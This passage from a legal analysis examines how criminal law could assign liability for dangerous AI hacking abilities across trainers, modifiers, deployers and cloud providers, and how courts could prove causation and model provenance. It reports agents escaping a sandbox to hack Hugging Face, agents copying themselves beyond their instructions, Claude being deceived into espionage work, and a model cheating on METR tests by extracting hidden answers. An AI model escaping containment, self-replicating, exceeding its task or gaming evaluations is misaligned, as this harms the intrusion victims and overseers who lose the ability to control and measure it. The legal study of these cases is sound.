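A statute would also have to specify whether it counts the tries a deployer allows or those the system uses. If the software stops at its first success, it stops before the ninth try in 49% of runs. Counting the tries allowed makes more sense for an offense about ability, because the deployer chooses that number in advance and luck doesn't affect it. But two strangers who each allow five tries would each have a lawful system with a 34% success rate, even though their ten tries together have the same chance of success as the illegal system. Conspiracy law would help the prosecution only if they had planned the split.

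Fixing the budget in the test would remove this problem. The law might cover any system that can pass with 100 million tokens, however many its owner uses. People could then check a system before running it. But at 100,000 tokens per try, that budget allows 1,000 tries, and the trainer's base model would pass almost every time if the tries were independent. A large fixed budget would therefore make the trainer responsible for an ability that appears only when somebody else pays for the computing.

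### Authors of scaffolding

Someone who writes and publishes scaffolding may never run it. This agent software contains no weights, so that person has made neither a model nor a complete system, and would be liable under a ban on either mainly for complicity in someone else's offense.

American prosecutors have won a conviction against a software author for intrusions that other people carried out. Taylor Huddleston wrote NanoCore, a program that controls computers remotely, and sold it on a hacking forum. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and a judge later sentenced him to 33 months in prison. He admitted that he intended some buyers to use the program maliciously, so the case gives little guidance on an author who publishes a general tool and merely expects some people to misuse it. American courts have also treated source code as speech, which would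 make a ban on publishing scaffolding harder to defend than a ban on running it.

England punishes some people who make hacking tools, even if they never use them. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article, which can be a computer program, intending that someone use it for hacking. It also covers anyone who supplies one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Someone who published attack scaffolding for security teams, but believed that thieves were likely to use it too, could fit the wording of the offense. Under their guidance, prosecutors consider whether the tool is mainly for crime and whether people widely use it for lawful work, which reduces that risk.

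### Cloud providers

If the deployer rents its chips, a cloud company stores the weights and does the calculations. The words "possess" and "operate", read literally, could both cover that company. The better view is that the customer operates the system, just as a cable customer who pressed record on a remote machine, and not the cable company, made the copy. The provider would also lack the mental element, because it would not notice the deployer's ten tries, which need only about 14 seconds of one H100's peak output.

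Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to check customers' identities and keep records. These proposals began with training, which involves long jobs for a few identifiable customers. Running models involves huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs, and inspecting each one would intrude on users' privacy.

A provider that ignores a victim's report about a particular customer knows much more. Even so, Just Security's comparison of FedEx and Backpage suggests that giving a criminal the same service as everyone else is weak evidence of intent to help. Engineers who configured the customer's system to get around safety filters would be at greater legal risk, because that help is specific to the crime.

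### Agents that start other agents

An AI agent is a model with scaffolding that lets it act toward a goal without a person approving each step. The definition in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes agents created by other agents, such as copies of themselves. Suppose the deployer starts one agent and allows it five tries. The agent starts a copy of itself, the copy makes five more tries, and together they pass the test. The deployer's original arrangement was lawful, but the agent it was running made the arrangement illegal by starting the copy.

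Causation is fairly easy to prove here. An AI agent is not a person in law, so if it copies itself, that doesn't break the chain of causation the way the drug user's choice did in *Kennedy*.

The mental element is harder. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a program that spread between computers much faster than he had expected and crashed machines across the country. An American court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, because he had intended to enter the computers without permission and the statute at that time did not require him to intend the damage. Similarly, a deployer who sends an agent to break into a network would have no defense if the agent recruited others. But *Morris* doesn't help prosecutors against someone who gave an agent a lawful task and never wanted an intrusion.

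Blycha and colleagues call it an open question whether the law should hold deployers strictly liable, including the person responsible for an agent that directs a swarm of others. They argue that, given the published incidents, deployers should expect harm from agents exceeding their instructions, even if nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do. That is an argument about negligence, but each published incident also makes it harder for deployers to deny that they knew of the risk, which recklessness requires.

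### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers trained nothing and never had the model's weights. They built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to divide the attacks into small tasks, and they told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions in each attack.

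Computer-crime laws fit these facts well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. People chose the targets and wanted the intrusions, and it makes no difference how much of the work they left to software. According to Just Security, AI assistance leaves the analysis of a user's guilt essentially unchanged.

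An offense defined by capability would add little, and its wording might not cover the attackers. A ban on training a dangerous model would not cover them, though a ban on making or operating a dangerous system could. Prosecutors would then have to show that the framework and Claude together met the statute's test. A few successes against about 30 real organizations would not prove that the two could succeed 50% of the time on a test network.

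Anthropic trained and ran Claude, so it could watch how customers used the model. Just Security calls such a company an operator and considers it more exposed to charges of helping users than a company that only creates models. But by Anthropic's account, the attackers had deceived the model about their purpose, and the company closed their accounts and notified victims when it found out. Nothing in that account suggests Anthropic wanted to help the attackers.

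### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had both trained and deployed the models, so there is no need to divide responsibility among unrelated parties. The case is difficult for prosecutors because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, it had turned off the usual safeguards and told the models to use "advanced exploitation" and "complex attack paths", but intended them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI therefore intended hacking only within its own test. That is lawful, so prosecutors can't treat the intention as guilty and transfer it to the attack on Hugging Face.

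The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't make it a crime to recklessly let software enter someone else's computer. Even its provisions on damage require intentional access without authorization or intentional damage. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that their developers designed them to hack other networks. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the question to that of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Such recklessness could support other charges if someone died, but it doesn't meet the hacking law's requirement of intent.

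Prosecutors might instead try to attribute the agents' own conduct to the company. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a corporation can be guilty of crimes its employees commit as part of their jobs and partly for its benefit. Just Security discusses whether the same rule could apply to AI agents. A court that respects the principle of legality should hesitate, because the statute in *New York Central* expressly attributed to a railroad the acts of people working for it. No statute does that for software, and it is unclear how a jury would decide whether a program had criminal intent.

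The FBI had not announced an investigation by September 24, 2026. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes and not punish someone who "created something lawfully" that a criminal later changed. That policy would spare the trainer in the example, and probably OpenAI too. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that nobody had filed criminal charges.

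Arizona has since opened a criminal investigation into different events. On November 18, its attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed that her office was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that rogue agents had entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành xâm nhập*. She did not name the banks or the other companies, and her office had not decided whether to bring charges. Alabama is investigating the Hugging Face attack under consumer-protection law, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

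California chose a civil suit, filed on November 16, 2026, against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people.

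The state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The larger figure is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

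OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

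The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Whether it ignored or missed them matters little to a nuisance claim but could decide a criminal case, since ignoring a warning can be reckless, while missing one is at most negligent. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the company has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Prosecutors would still have to establish who knew about that gap and whether those people understood what it could lead to.

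An offense defined by capability would avoid the problem of intent. If the law forbade deploying a system that can break into networks, even for internal use, prosecutors would have to prove only that OpenAI knew or suspected that its models could do this. OpenAI was running the test to measure that ability. But the same law would also make careful tests illegal, unless it exempted tests in a secure environment. A court would then have to decide whether this sandbox was secure enough.

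### Should whoever runs the system be guilty?

An online forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes treating anyone who deploys a model as if they had done whatever the model does. OpenAI would be guilty of hacking Hugging Face. Google would be responsible if it ran another company's open model on its own machines, and so would a private person who ran one at home. A company that only rented out hardware would not be responsible. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent.

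The argument is that the law works best when it holds whoever can best prevent a harm fully responsible for it. The deployer chooses the task, tools, permissions and budget, and can usually stop the system. A commenter on the post adds that liability without fault, unlike liability for negligence, gives companies no reason to avoid gathering evidence of danger.

Other commenters accept this for damages but not for crimes. One says that if his dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bills, but it would be "deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. The post's author answers that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter replies that American prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee, so the comparison supports the proposal less than the author wants. The proposal would also be hardest on individuals, because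 they can go to prison while companies can only be fined. The author would treat individuals more leniently.

The deployer may also know less about the model than anyone else involved. In the example, the trainer has its own test results and the modifier knows what the training examples taught, while the deployer has only a downloaded file and perhaps a page of documentation. A law that imposed guilt without fault would punish the deployer for an ability that the others could have discovered more easily, or had discovered and kept secret. Sending the deployer to prison would do little to make the others share what they know.

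But a deployer can see that some ways of running a model are dangerous without knowing its success rate. Giving an agent hacking tools, open internet access and no limit on copying itself is risky with almost any capable model, and the deployer controls all three. A legislature could punish people who knowingly run agents this way. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators", according to Mills. If Congress takes up that bill, it will have to decide whether operators are guilty only when they knew of the danger or whenever their agents break into computers.

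## How could a court establish which step produced the ability?

A court could have experts rerun the system with one contribution removed at a time, to see whether it still passes a test for the dangerous ability. Researchers call this ablation. It answers the but-for question directly, but only if the experts have the right weights and software, know whose work they are removing, and agree on the test.

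### Removing one contribution at a time

In the original example, the deployer's system passed so narrowly, at 57%, that it needed every contribution. The invented figures below describe a stronger system, for which the answer is less obvious. Scaffolding doubles the success rate on a single try, and fine-tuning multiplies it by five. The last column again assumes independent tries.

| Arrangement | Success on one try | At least one success in ten tries |
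|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2% | 18% |
| Base model with scaffolding | 4% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 10% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned model with scaffolding | 20% | 89% |

The complete system makes ten tries and succeeds 89% of the time. The ablation gives these results:

| What the experts remove | Remaining success rate | Still passes at 50%? | Still passes at 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 65% | Yes | No |
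| Fine-tuning | 34% | No | No |
| Nine of the ten tries | 20% | No | No |

If the threshold for passing is 50%, fine-tuning and repeated tries are each but-for causes of the system passing, but scaffolding is not. Raising the threshold to 70% makes scaffolding a but-for cause too, even though the system is the same.

Courts convict people, so an ablation used at trial should remove everything the defendant contributed. If the deployer wrote the scaffolding and also paid for the tries, removing both leaves the modifier's model with one try, where it scores 10%, so the deployer is a but-for cause at either threshold. If a separate programmer published the scaffolding, that programmer is a but-for cause only at the 70% threshold.

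### The but-for test in *Burrage*

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), Justice Scalia explained for the US Supreme Court why merely contributing to a result is usually not enough. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after taking it with oxycodone and other drugs. Burrage faced a 20-year minimum sentence only if the death resulted from the heroin. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, but the Supreme Court disagreed and reversed the conviction on that count.

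Scalia used baseball to illustrate the point. If a team wins 1–0, the victory results from its only home run. If it wins 5–2, nobody would say the victory resulted from one early home run, even though that run helped. The scaffolding is like the home run in the 5–2 game if the threshold is 50%, since the system would have passed anyway, and like the home run in the 1–0 game if the threshold is 70%.

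A court would probably read an offense of "causing" a model to have an ability in the same way, unless the statute indicated otherwise. Congress could instead punish anyone who "contributes to" the ability, as the Court said it could have done for drug deaths. Some state courts already accept a "substantial" or "contributing" factor as a cause, and five states have statutes on concurrent causes. Under the Arkansas statute, a person escapes liability if the other causes were clearly sufficient and that person's act was clearly insufficient. Whoever wrote the scaffolding would therefore escape liability at the 50% threshold, because fine-tuning and ten tries reach 65% without the scaffolding, while scaffolding alone raises the base model only to 4%.

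The but-for test has a well-known gap when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the deployer installs two attack tools by different authors, and either tool alone would have taken the system past the threshold. Removing one would still leave the system past it, so neither tool's author is a but-for cause. The usual example in criminal law is two people who, acting independently, fatally wound the same victim at the same moment. Courts generally hold both attackers responsible, but the Court in *Burrage* neither accepted nor rejected that rule.

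A court also can't use an ablation to decide whether a later person's informed choice relieves an earlier contributor of liability. If deploying a system that passes the test is itself the crime, prosecutors don't need an ablation to convict the deployer.

### Why guilt has no percentages

An expert could also assign each contribution a share of the ability, but each share depends on what else is already in place. Fine-tuning adds 8 percentage points to the base model on a single try, but about 55 points to a system that already has scaffolding and ten tries. The Shapley value averages a contribution's effect over every order in which people could have added the parts. By this method, repeated tries account for 49% of the total gain, fine-tuning for 36% and scaffolding for 15%.

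Those numbers might help a civil court divide damages, but they don't help a criminal court decide guilt, because a person either committed the offense or did not. Two people who rob a bank together are each guilty of the whole robbery. If guilt were divided into shares, each robber could reduce his own by recruiting another. A judge can still consider their different roles at sentencing.

Percentages are also hard to reconcile with the standard of proof. One expert in *Burrage* thought Banka's death would have been much less likely without the heroin. Scalia asked whether it would be enough that a drug made death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and concluded that such uncertainty was incompatible with proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

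The experts in that case could not test whether Banka would have died without the heroin. Experts on an AI system can rerun its attack thousands of times without the scaffolding, so they may be able to answer the but-for question much more firmly than a doctor can.

### Proving that one model came from another

Before experts can remove the modifier's work, prosecutors have to show that the deployer's model contains that work. Public labels are weak evidence. Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, has a field for naming a model's parent, but it is optional and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research that found more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent.

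If investigators have both models' weights, they can get very strong evidence of whether the models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units that perform small calculations, and their order doesn't affect the output. Training starts from random weights, so unit 500 in one model has no special similarity to unit 500 in an unrelated model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checked whether the matched units were in the same positions. This gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

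Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models for relatedness and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion further tokens. The test also did not flag two models as related when they differed only in random starting weights and data order. Someone who modifies a model can defeat the test by shuffling the model's units, but the researchers built a second version that realigns them first. That version also separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, though it doesn't give an exact p-value. Neither version shows which model came first, and two models with a common ancestor can match as closely as a parent and child.

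A trainer's records can help show which of two models was derived from the other. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether how well a suspect model remembered text matched the order of a particular trainer's data. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and obtained p-values of about 10^-8 or less in all but six cases. The test requires the trainer's record of the order, but only query access to the suspect model. Their results also suggested that the documentation of one widely used research model named the wrong version of its training data, so a court should check even an honest developer's documentation.

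Without weights or training records, investigators can only compare the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives models the same random prompts and checks whether a suspected derivative agrees with its supposed parent more often than with unrelated models. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test identified were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, nearly all the identified relationships were real.

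A method that is wrong in one accusation out of ten or twenty can give investigators a lead but can't prove a crime by itself. Asking the models more questions made false accusations more common, because the method began to detect resemblances between unrelated models. With four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships on the more varied benchmark were real. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Kuditipudi and colleagues object to this general approach because independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than related models do.

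Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool on the principle that a false accusation is the worst error. It samples a small part of the weights, gives no verdict in doubtful cases, and reports only that a model is "statistically consistent" with a given parent. It identified the right parent for 13 of 13 models and made no false match in 107 difficult comparisons, but the true false-match rate could still be nearly 3%. If police scanned all of Hugging Face, even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 2,900 false matches. A match is much stronger evidence if something else had already led investigators to the suspect.

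The tool can also estimate each parent's share of a merged model's weights, if the user supplies a list of possible parents. The maker of one model had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30% for its three parents, and the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. These shares don't show how much each parent contributed to a particular ability.

Distillation is harder to prove because the student model doesn't inherit any of its teacher's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a student and an earlier version of it predict the supposed teacher's outputs. Distillation should improve the student's predictions for its own teacher more than for other models. On seven public models, the method was right in 26 of 28 trials after calibration on other students of the same teacher. In a separate experiment where the calibration had not included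 the teacher, accuracy was 60.5%, with false detections in 5 of 19 cases. The method failed completely when it used only the teacher's final answers without the reasoning, and final answers are all that some companies reveal.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, report a preliminary test that detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but they used only one teacher. A company can also prepare evidence by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in its model's choice of words. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that students trained on watermarked text inherited a detectable trace of it.

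People who modify a model for malicious use may unintentionally damage the evidence of its origin. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify a model's ancestry from its internal pattern for refusing requests. The pattern survived ordinary fine-tuning and merging but was vulnerable to attacks on the model's safety training. Someone building an intrusion tool would have good reason to carry out such attacks.

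### How much depends on the examiner

Even if everyone agrees on where a model came from, experts can disagree about what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

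Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

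METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures robust. If a statute banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be legal under METR's usual scoring and illegal under either alternative, even though the weights and the recorded attempts would be the same. A defense lawyer would need only one qualified expert who preferred the usual scoring to raise a serious doubt.

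How a court should treat cheating depends on what the statute is meant to prevent. If the statute concerns software engineering, a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. If it concerns breaking into computers, finding a hole in the test environment may be good evidence of the forbidden ability. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The choice of harness also matters, as the 37-point gap between two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

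The range can be wide even without a dispute over cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. A court would also ask how independent METR was. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval for its post, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

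### What investigators would need to keep

A convincing ablation needs the system as it was at the time of the alleged offense. The most useful records would be these:

| Record | What it could help prove |
|---|---|
| The weights at each handover, with dated hashes | What each person received and passed on |
| Training examples, settings and intermediate versions | When the ability appeared and what the modifier was trying to achieve |
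| Scaffolding code, prompts and tool permissions | What the deployer added |
| Logs of tries, token limits and results | How much inference the deployer allowed and whether it knew of any successes |
| A copy of the test network | Whether the experts repeated the test under the original conditions |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a trainer publishes a model's hash on the day of release, a court can tell if the trainer later substitutes a weaker model. Logs are easier to falsify, so copies held by a cloud provider or another third party are better evidence than a defendant's own.

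Much of this material may be gone by the time of a trial. Someone who runs a model at home has no particular reason to keep logs, and has a reason to delete them if guilty. A statute could require companies to preserve records for several years, but it would also have to exempt investigators and courts from any ban on possessing forbidden weights. The defense would also need secure access, because a defendant can hardly challenge an ablation that only the prosecution's experts can run.

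If the records are available, experts can reduce the role of chance by repeating the test. Suppose the system's true success rate without scaffolding is 65%. To have a 90% chance of showing, at the 1% significance level, that it passes a 50% threshold, experts would need about 140 runs of ten tries each. Showing that it falls short of a 70% threshold would take about 1,200 runs, because 65% is so close to 70%. The 1,200 runs would need less than five hours of one H100 chip's peak output, though resetting the test network before each run might take much longer.

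A low p-value is not proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because it measures only the chance of a misleading result if the experts' assumptions are correct, and the jury has to decide whether they are. Federal judges can exclude scientific evidence if the method is unreliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), they consider whether others have tested and reviewed the method and how often it gives wrong results. Many of the provenance methods are new, and their error rates come from small collections of models whose makers mostly weren't hiding anything.

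### Fixing the test in advance

A legislature could avoid many of these disputes by writing the test conditions into the definition of the offense. Drunk-driving laws similarly let prosecutors use an approved method to show that a driver's blood alcohol was above a stated limit, instead of proving that the driver was impaired.

For AI, the law would have to specify the tasks, the scaffolding, the number of tries, the token limit and how to score refusals and cheating. To allow for measurement error, it could require the lower end of a 99% confidence interval to be above the threshold. If the threshold were 50%, a system that succeeded in 89 of 100 runs would count as forbidden, because the lower end would be about 80%. A system that succeeded in 55 of 100 would not, because chance could explain the result.

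An agency could set these details, just as officials add new drugs to the list of controlled substances, but it would have to publish them before the conduct took place. If the test were fully public, a modifier could train a model to fail it while keeping the ability. So the agency could publish the rules and some practice networks but keep the official test's networks secret.

Fixed conditions also affect who is responsible, as the example of a large token budget showed. On this section's figures, with standard scaffolding that works as well as the deployer's, the results would be:

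| Official test conditions | Trainer's model | Modifier's model |
|---|---|---|
| One try, no scaffolding | 2% | 10% |
| Ten tries, standard scaffolding | 34% | 89% |
| Twenty tries, standard scaffolding | 56% | 99% |

With a 50% threshold, neither the trainer's model nor the modifier's fine-tuned version is forbidden if the test allows one try. If it allows ten, only the fine-tuned version is forbidden. If it allows twenty, the trainer's model is already forbidden before the modifier fine-tunes it.
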